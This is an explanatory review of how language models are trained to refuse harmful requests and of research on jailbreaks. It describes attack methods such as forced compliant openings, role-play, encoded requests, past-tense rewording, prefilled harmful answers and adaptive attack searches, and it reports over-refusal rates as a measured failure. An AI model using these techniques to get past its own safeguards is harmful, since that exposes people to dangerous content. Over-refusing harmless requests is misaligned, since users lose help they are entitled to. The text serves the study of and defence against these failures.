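The first term is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a numerical feature of the answer, usually the probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers generated four answers of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer outscored each worse one by at least one point. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the judging model's instructions.

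At Quillby's, the helpfulness score might be 3 for an answer containing the recipe and 0 for any refusal. The rules could add 2 points for a clear refusal, subtract 1 for scolding the customer and subtract 6 for revealing a recipe. An answer with the recipe would then total −3, a polite refusal 2 and a scolding refusal 1. The polite refusal would score 5 points more than the answer with the recipe, the same gap that raised refusals to 94% in the earlier example.

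After repairing the human comparison data that had caused the blanket refusals, Mu and colleagues compared three models on harmful and harmless prompts. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Source of safety reward | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
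| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model had the best combined score, but that score weights unsafe answers and false refusals equally. On 790 unsafe requests from real chatbot conversations, the rule-based model produced disallowed content 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human comparisons. The difference was smaller when two other automatic judges rated the answers, but the rule-based model's were still unsafe about four times as often. A developer guarding against biological weapons might reasonably choose the model trained on human comparisons, even though it wrongly refuses more requests.

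### Training a model to reason about the policy

In all these methods, the developer's policy shapes the scores or the examples, but the model does not learn the policy's text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the text to *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It added the relevant part of its policy to each safety-related prompt and had the model reason about that policy before answering. It filtered the results using a reward model with access to the policy. It then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so the model learned to recall the policy without seeing it. The same reward model then supplied scores for reinforcement learning.

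In OpenAI's tests, o1, a model trained this way, was better than its predecessor GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also a more capable kind of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this safety training. In one published chain of thought, o1 decodes a disguised request for help evading the police, checks it against the policy and refuses.

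In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open models with a version of deliberative alignment, using reasoning examples written by other, usually larger, models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, even after reinforcement learning. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that had led to an unsafe answer when sampled once led to safe answers more than half the time.

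When the models gave unsafe answers, their internal activity also tended to be closer to that of the original model. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had the least similar activity cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful prompts, but somewhat reduced accuracy elsewhere. These results fit the reweighting formula, in which unsafe answers become less likely but never disappear. The findings come from models with at most 14 billion weights that learned from other models' reasoning, so they may not apply to OpenAI's much larger models.

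### An open recipe for harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its procedure. They developed and published their own recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), using a model with 1.5 billion weights.

They began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful prompts. They kept this round light on purpose, because longer training made the model's answers less varied and left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to explore. The next stage used 2,000 prompts in varying proportions:

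- harmful requests, including some that the researchers had found by attacking the model
- ordinary harmless requests
- ambiguous requests, which were harmless but looked dangerous

Answers to harmful prompts received a safety reward. An automatic moderation tool scored each of these answers from 0 to 1 for harm in several categories. The reward was 1 if the highest score, s, was below 0.1, and 1 − s otherwise. Answers to harmless and ambiguous prompts received a helpfulness reward between 0 and 1 from a general reward model. In both cases, the reward was 0 if the answer lacked properly formatted reasoning.

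The mix of training prompts matters because an empty reply to a harmful prompt is perfectly safe. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly approached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. After they added harmless prompts, refusing everything no longer earned the highest reward. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced over-refusal further without making the model less safe. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more often.

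The researchers tested the models with four kinds of jailbreak on 400 harmful requests, and measured over-refusal on a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a given level of over-refusal, TARS was safer than supervised training on the same prompts and safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning. In one of the attacks, another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. When half the training prompts were harmful, the TARS model resisted 94% of these attacks, compared with 73% for the supervised model. These figures exclude replies without properly formatted reasoning, which were about 5% of the supervised model's replies and very few of the TARS model's.

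The penalty for drift can explain few of the remaining failures. TARS used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, so even a reward gap of 0.05 would give Δ/β = 50 and an ideal refusal rate of almost 100%. The formula applies only roughly, because the training algorithm rescales rewards. More likely causes are mistakes in the scores, training that ended before the model reached the ideal refusal rate, and attacks unlike the training prompts.

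### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

When training rewards a model for refusing the right requests, the model has to choose between answering and declining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the trouble this causes. The researchers asked the reasoning model o3 in two different ways for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. It answered fully when the request looked like a calculation and refused when the request sounded more like a plan, although the information in a full answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

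Their alternative, *safe-completions*, trains the model to help as far as the policy allows. It builds on deliberative alignment but changes the reward to

reward = h × s,

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. A serious violation of the policy gives s = 0, which wipes out the reward however helpful the answer is.

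Suppose a customer asks Quillby's how to make ginger biscuits as chewy as the bakery's. The full recipe might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice on making biscuits chewy, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, would earn 0.7. The curt refusal could have earned the maximum reward if the model were simply rewarded for refusing.

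Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to test two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was clearly harmless or malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored on average more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the other version's. Some of that gain came from the scoring method, which gave a bare refusal the lowest score.

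Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the two versions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. The prompts came from ordinary use, so the results are little evidence of how the model would hold up against someone determined to get unsafe answers from it.

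OpenAI used safe-completions to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so safe-completions may not explain the whole improvement.

Anthropic has disclosed a similar aim. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that both complied with its policies and were more helpful. This appeared in the model's system card, the safety and testing document released with it in February 2025. Both companies have since released several generations of models, and their methods may have changed.

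Researchers have continued to look for alternatives to bare refusals. In *WALKSAFE*, Pan, Tian and colleagues remove the harmful parts of a request and train the model to answer what remains. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

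## Why do reworded requests get past a model trained to refuse?

Refusal training uses a limited set of prompts, but users can word a request however they like. Whether the model refuses a new wording depends on what it learned from the training prompts. Researchers have offered several explanations for why it often learns too little. Most of these concern different stages of the failure, so more than one can apply to the same jailbreak.

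### Helpfulness against refusal

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out that a user can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict, a problem they call *competing objectives*.

Suppose a customer asks Quillby's assistant for the ginger biscuit recipe and insists on a style of answer that an ordinary refusal wouldn't fit. The style request looks harmless, and training has rewarded the assistant for following such requests. Once the assistant has begun in that style, its answer no longer looks like a refusal. In the text it learned from, answers that begin helpfully usually continue that way, so it is likely to go on to give the recipe.

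Wei and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on 32 harmful prompts, along with controls that had the same form but did not create the conflict. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting. Telling it not to use the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those instructions cut this to zero. The extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the successes, although the comparison of openings is based on only seven successful prompts against two.

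They trace the conflict to the training objective, which penalises a model for drifting from its starting point even while it learns to refuse, and they argue that making models larger will not remove it. Under the reward formula, however, a large enough gap in reward outweighs that penalty on any prompt that training covers. The results for role-play, in which the user asks the model to speak as an unrestricted character, support this. The best role-play attack worked on 75% of the prompts against GPT-4 but on none against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. The training was crude, since Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role-play. Still, the result suggests that developers can resolve a particular conflict in favour of refusal, and that competing objectives weaken refusal most on prompts unlike those used in training.

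### Abilities that reach further than safety training

Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this problem *mismatched generalisation*. Their clearest example is a request written in a text encoding. GPT-4 had learned the encoding from its training text, and the attack worked on 34% of the 32 prompts. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the question.

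*JailMeter* (2026) reports a similar effect in a comparison of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they failed to follow elaborate instructions. Overall, though, the attacks succeeded less often on newer models. New abilities make new jailbreaks possible, but better safety training can more than offset the added risk.

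Combining techniques produced the strongest attacks of 2023. The best combination against GPT-4 worked on 94% of the 32 prompts, and the best against Claude v1.3 worked on 84%. Direct requests worked on 3% and 0%, respectively. For every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On a further 317 prompts, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Wei and colleagues checked by hand whether answers were on topic, not whether they were correct, so some may have been of little use to an attacker. Both models are long obsolete.

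*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques. The attacks are based on the hypothesis that a model may resist each technique separately but not all of them together. Combinations are hard to cover in training because their number multiplies with each new technique.

Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag an encoded request it can't decode. But they did not have access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could only infer what it lacked. A more direct test is to add the missing examples to the training data and see whether the attack stops working.

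### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very simple rewording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 attempts per request. An attack on a request counted as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers to be a jailbreak. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

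| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, and allowing 20 attempts raised the rate further. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to this previously unknown attack than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but much better at resisting a known one, in which the attacker adds a string of characters found by automated search. According to a stricter judge, the past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o, while the added strings worked on 47% and 1%.

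To test whether missing examples caused the failures, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ordinary conversations mixed with past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the new data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. With 5% refusals, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. With 30%, it refused 61% of them.

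Coverage therefore matters, as mismatched generalisation would lead one to expect. But the developer has to know about the rewording in advance, and the cure can teach a model to be suspicious of a whole class of innocent questions. (Consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a request and its rewordings alike, is an attempt at a more general cure.)

It remains unclear why refusals carry over to other languages much better than to another tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to represent past and present differently, though they did not test this. They also found that the attack worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain more telltale words. That would mean the refusals depended partly on specific words.

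Models may also answer past-tense requests because a question about the past is not quite the same request, and a historian might deserve an answer to it. OpenAI's o1 models reason about a written policy before they answer, yet the past-tense attack still succeeded on 78% to 84% of requests. In summaries of their reasoning, the request was often identified as possibly harmful but then treated as history. The models detected the possible harm in those cases but set too loose a limit on detail. Many of the answers were also vague, and the stricter judge counted successes on only 50% of requests, so some of the headline figures for the attack may reflect lenient judging.

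*Mood Matters* (2026) extends the test beyond tense to grammatical mood and voice. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) found that an adaptive attack built on past-tense wording still worked on recent image generators. Current text models are generally much harder to persuade. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for example, a single persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.42% to 7.63% of attempts, depending on the model.

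### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes its answer one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases.

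In one experiment, researchers took models without any safety training and started each answer with a stock refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for a Llama-2 model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for a Gemma model. In ordinary text, someone who begins by declining seldom goes on to comply, and the models had learned this in pre-training. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal phrase.

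To check whether it does, the researchers compared models before and after safety training on the text of harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. For a harmful answer h made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability is

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) × π(h₂, h₃, …|x, h₁).

Suppose Quillby's assistant has a 0.1% chance of starting to reveal the recipe and a 90% chance of finishing if it starts. It would reveal the recipe in 0.09% of its answers, so it would pass most tests. But if a customer can get it to start, the chance that it reveals the recipe is 90%.

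Neither stage of ordinary training does much to lower that 90%. People who write example answers do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful continuations, so low rewards have few chances to discourage them.

Qi and colleagues found that supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer led Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce harmful content for 42.1% of the instructions. Supplying 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%. An attacker can do this directly with a downloaded model, or through an interface that lets customers write the start of the answer, as Anthropic's did at the time. Someone with only a chat window has to use indirect methods, such as telling the model how to begin its answer or repeating the request until the answer begins differently. Shallow refusal helps explain why attacks based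 on competing objectives succeed. It explains less about why changing the tense of a request works, because the model often fails to detect a harmful request at the start, though it may be why the model doesn't stop later.

The remedy is to train the model to refuse part-way through an answer. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, training used the refusal as a normal reply to the instruction. The other half, it placed the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100. A second set of examples, made up of harmless instructions x′ and the model's original answers y′, preserved its ordinary behaviour. Training reduced the average of

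0.2 × [−log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + 0.8 × [−log π(y′ | x′)].

After this training, supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer worked for 4.5% of the instructions, down from 57.0%. The success rate of repeated sampling under varied settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The rate for strings found by automated search, which are usually chosen to make an agreeable opening likely, fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model also became slightly less useful, with its answers beating those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

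Later studies support the idea that refusals can extend deeper into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity increasingly distinguishes harmful from harmless content as an answer goes on. The distinction is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This suggests that models have the information needed to stop but do not use it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens.

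### A training loss that neglects the refusal

That standard method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the ideal model, which anyone can rearrange to give the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when training compares two of them. If y_s is a safe answer and y_h a harmful one, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

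loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_s|x) / π_ref(y_s|x)] − β log[π(y_h|x) / π_ref(y_h|x)]).

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, identify two reasons why this loss suits refusal poorly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making the harmful answer less likely without making the refusal more likely. Suppose β is 0.5 and the harmful answer falls to one ten-thousandth of its original probability while the refusal's probability doesn't change. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01, and the training signal that raises the refusal's probability shrinks to about 2% of its starting strength, so training nearly stops before the refusal has become any more likely.

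DPO also doesn't directly penalise answers outside the training pairs, so probability taken from the harmful answer can move to a third answer that might also be harmful. At Quillby's, the assistant might become less likely to give the recipe as a list and more likely to give it as a story.

Their alternative, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), handles the two aims separately. One part of its loss raises the probability of a refusal, including when a harmful answer has already begun, and this effect does not weaken as the gap grows. The other part lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for turning an answer into a refusal. Training also includes ordinary harmless examples.

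The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. In a multi-turn attack, the user leads up to the harmful request over several messages. Representation rerouting is a rival method that disrupts the model's internal activity when the model starts to produce harmful content.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Optimised string | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
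| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| Examples of refusing part-way | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% |

DPO did much worse than the other preference and example-based methods when the attacker supplied an opening, which fits the criticism of its loss. Against optimised strings, DPO was about as good as training on examples of refusing part-way. Training on those examples alone accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over the original model in the first column. None of the DOOR methods helped much against multi-turn attacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained no long conversations. W-DOOR did better on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where it cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%. On both models, it also slightly raised the refusal rate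 on a test of over-refusal.

### How different methods build a refusal

All this evidence comes from what models write. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also studied how training changes a model internally to produce refusals. They trained each of three open models, which had no previous safety training, in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and by ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

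Each cell below shows the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, followed by a slash and the refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Examples | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
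| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO resisted jailbreaks best on every model, and plain examples caused the most over-refusal. However, the comparison isolates the training method less cleanly than the researchers intended. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they trained it on 11,179 prompts built from safety data, while the other methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They also detected over-refusal with a list of phrases, which is unreliable.

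Nguyen and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a *refusal direction*, a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In all three models, the directions produced by training on examples and by ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. The researchers then copied parts of the internal activity from one prompt to another to find which components affected refusal. In the Llama model trained on plain examples, a single *attention head*, a component that carries information between positions in the text, had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. With ORPO, the effect was spread over many components.

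They link this structure to the attacks that worked. Llama and Gemma models trained on plain examples were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings. They attribute this to the models' reliance on attention heads that respond to particular words. Qwen relied on other components and was more vulnerable to encoded requests. The explanation fits Llama better than Gemma, because they found refusal spread evenly across Gemma's components. With only three models, the pattern could also have other causes.

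The researchers wanted refusal to meet three conditions: it should not depend on a few fragile components, it should be independent of the model's general abilities, and it should be correctable through small, targeted changes. No method met all three. After Llama was trained on examples, strengthening its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and strengthening it further lowered accuracy to zero. The same intervention barely changed Gemma's accuracy. Adjusting single attention heads did not work reliably on either model and could make Llama repeat itself endlessly.

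Nguyen and colleagues call the result a trilemma, but it comes from nine trained models and does not establish that the properties are incompatible. They fault ORPO partly for over-refusal, which they count as a failure to separate safety from ability even though Gemma's accuracy held up. They also left out reinforcement learning, the approach behind most of the commercial systems described earlier, and tested no model with more than 9 billion weights.

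### A proof that some prompt exists

Could better training ever make a model refuse under every wording? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions it could not. They describe a model's output as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three main assumptions:

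- α is greater than zero, however small
- P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt
- in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities

For any positive ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

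(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The argument resembles the way a reader works out who wrote an anonymous letter. After a prompt s, the odds that the model will continue as P₋ are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

If the prompt consists of text typical of P₋, each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β or more. The odds start out tiny but grow exponentially with the prompt's length, so P₋ eventually dominates.

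Suppose β is 10 and log(1/α) is 20, which gives the ill-behaved component a weight of about one in 500 million. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. Choosing the best of several answers also helps little, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

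The proof assumes that the model is a mixture with one component that keeps behaving badly for as long as the text continues. This is a stronger assumption than the reward formula supports, because the formula only ensures that every answer remains possible. If a model had at least a 50% chance of making the next sentence good after any run of bad ones, a run of 30 bad sentences would have a probability below one in a billion, and the probability would approach zero as the run got longer. A component that always behaves badly could not then keep a fixed weight in the mixture. Training a model to refuse part-way through an answer makes this kind of recovery more likely, so the theorem does not show that such training must fail.

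The theorem concerns only whether a prompt exists, so one objection is that the prompt could be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues reply that their proof also provides a way to find it, which is to draw the prompt from the ill-behaved component. When they tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, the model began to behave badly after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But nobody knows how to extract the true component from a model, so they used a copy retrained to behave badly. A user with only a chat window has no such copy, although someone with the means could retrain a different open model and hope that its prompts transfer. The experiment also tested traits such as disagreeableness, which may be easier to bring out than detailed help with a weapon.

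Even a short prompt can be very hard to find by blind search. If each of three sentences could be any of 10,000, there would be a trillion possible prompts, and trying them all at one per second would take about 32,000 years. But people who write jailbreaks don't search blindly, and in 2024 changing the tense of a request was often enough to get past a model's refusal training.

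## How is robustness measured, and how do current models do?

Researchers usually measure robustness by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an answer judged harmful. Two teams can attack the same model and get very different rates if one team counts attempts differently, gives the attacker more tries or uses a more lenient judge.

### What counts as an attempt

Suppose testers try ten wordings of a request for each of Quillby's 40 secret recipes, and 20 of the 400 attempts produce a recipe. The success rate per attempt is 5%. If those 20 successes exposed eight different recipes, the rate per recipe is 20%. If no wording worked on more than five recipes, the testers found no universal jailbreak. The bakery should probably worry most about the rate per recipe, since a single successful attempt is enough to expose a recipe.

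Adding weak attacks to a test lowers the overall rate of harmful answers without making the model any safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) first reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in about 11.5% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware. That figure pooled every attack in the study, and most of the attempts used simple disguises that almost never worked. A revised version counted only two other kinds of attack, and the rate for the same model and subject was 26.7%, even though the judging was stricter.

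Results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several versions of OpenAI's model, some without the classifiers that normally screen biology requests. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused all of them, still without the classifiers. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals.

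Results can even depend on when a model is tested. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to a fixed set of biology prompts after release. Most scores were flat from early October to early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

### Many tries at a small chance

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

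1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

Real tries are not independent, however. Some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others, so a run of failures suggests that the next try will fail too. In an extreme case, 1% of requests succeed on every try and the other 99% never do. The average success rate per try is 1%, but 100 tries at each request succeed on only 1% of requests, rather than the 63% expected if tries were independent.

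The past-tense attack on GPT-4o shows the same effect. A single try had a 57% success rate, and 20 tries worked on 88% of the requests. If the tries had been independent, 20 of them would have worked on practically all the requests.

The chance of success may also rise if a user learns something from each refusal, or fall if the service closes accounts after repeated attempts.

People also differ in skill and persistence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, covers a red-teaming contest held in November 2026. The 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. At that rate, someone making 25 independent tries would have a better than even chance of success. The contestants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, yet about three quarters never succeeded. Many presumably gave up after a few messages, so the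 average overstates how many a typical contestant sent, but the successes were clearly concentrated among a minority.

A success rate means little unless the attacker's budget is also reported. In Franco's study, one "attempt" can be an automated search that sends dozens of prompts. With a very large budget, a test shows whether anyone can break the model at all. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with leading developers, Davies reports that his team broke every frontier model it tested, although better safeguards had made the work much harder.

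### Why judges miscount

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model decide which ones are harmful. These judges tend to overcount harmful answers, as does checking answers against a list of refusal phrases. Franco notes that a single judge often gives an answer a higher score for opening in a compliant tone, even when the rest is harmless or vague.

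*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made widely known the problem of "empty" jailbreaks, which get the model to stop refusing but produce nothing useful. The StrongREJECT scoring method gives a refusal zero and grades any other answer on how specific and convincing it is, so a compliant but useless reply scores low.

Judges can also miss harmful answers if they read only the opening. Franco read a sample of answers that the judges had unanimously called harmful and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing, then supplied what the user had asked for.

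Even an accurate judge overcounts when real successes are rare. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If those error rates applied everywhere, a true success rate of t would produce a measured rate of

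0.764t + 0.023(1 − t).

A true success rate of 1% would then be measured as 3.0%, with three quarters of the reported successes false, while a true rate of 50% would be measured as 39.4%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. The best-defended models have true rates well below that, so a small false-positive rate can account for most of their measured rate.

One remedy is to use several judges. Franco's first version counted an answer as harmful if two of three judging models labeled it harmful. One of the three gave that label to almost every answer, so in practice one vote from either of the others was enough. The revised version used five judges and required four to agree. With this change alone, and the same models, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 11.5% to 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% against Claude Fable 5.

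### Attackers who adapt

A *static attack* is a prompt or transformation that stays the same whatever the defence. An *adaptive attack* changes according to how the model or its safeguards respond. Static attacks are easy to run and repeat, so researchers often use them to show that a new defence works. But anyone designing a defence can study the known attacks first, and a real attacker can then study the defence.

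Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one by repeatedly generating prompts, scoring the results and building on whatever came closest to working. They used four kinds of search:

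- gradient-based search, which uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a prompt would help
- reinforcement learning, which trains another language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that do well
- evolutionary search, in which a language model makes variations on the most promising prompts
- human red-teaming, through an online competition with more than 500 participants

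The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 proved robust.

One of the defences, RPO, adds a protective text to the model's instructions, which its designers had optimised to block a collection of known and automatically generated jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time, and those using gradient-based search 96%. Two defences against prompt injection, which make the user's real task more prominent, had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of static attacks. Attacks using evolutionary search got past both more than 95% of the time.

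Three of the other defences trained the model itself on examples of attacks. One of these, Circuit Breakers, did not hold up against adaptive attacks either, although its method, representation rerouting, did well against optimised strings in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

Training on known attacks can teach a model what those attacks look like but not what they share with new ones, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the past tense. An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that the training examples didn't cover. A near-zero attack success rate on a static test may therefore show only that the defence works against the attacks in that test.

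Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and some of their methods needed access to the model's weights or output probabilities, which ordinary chat users do not have. They also tested each defence alone, whereas commercial developers combine several. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so a 90% success rate in their tests does not mean that an ordinary user would succeed nine times in ten.

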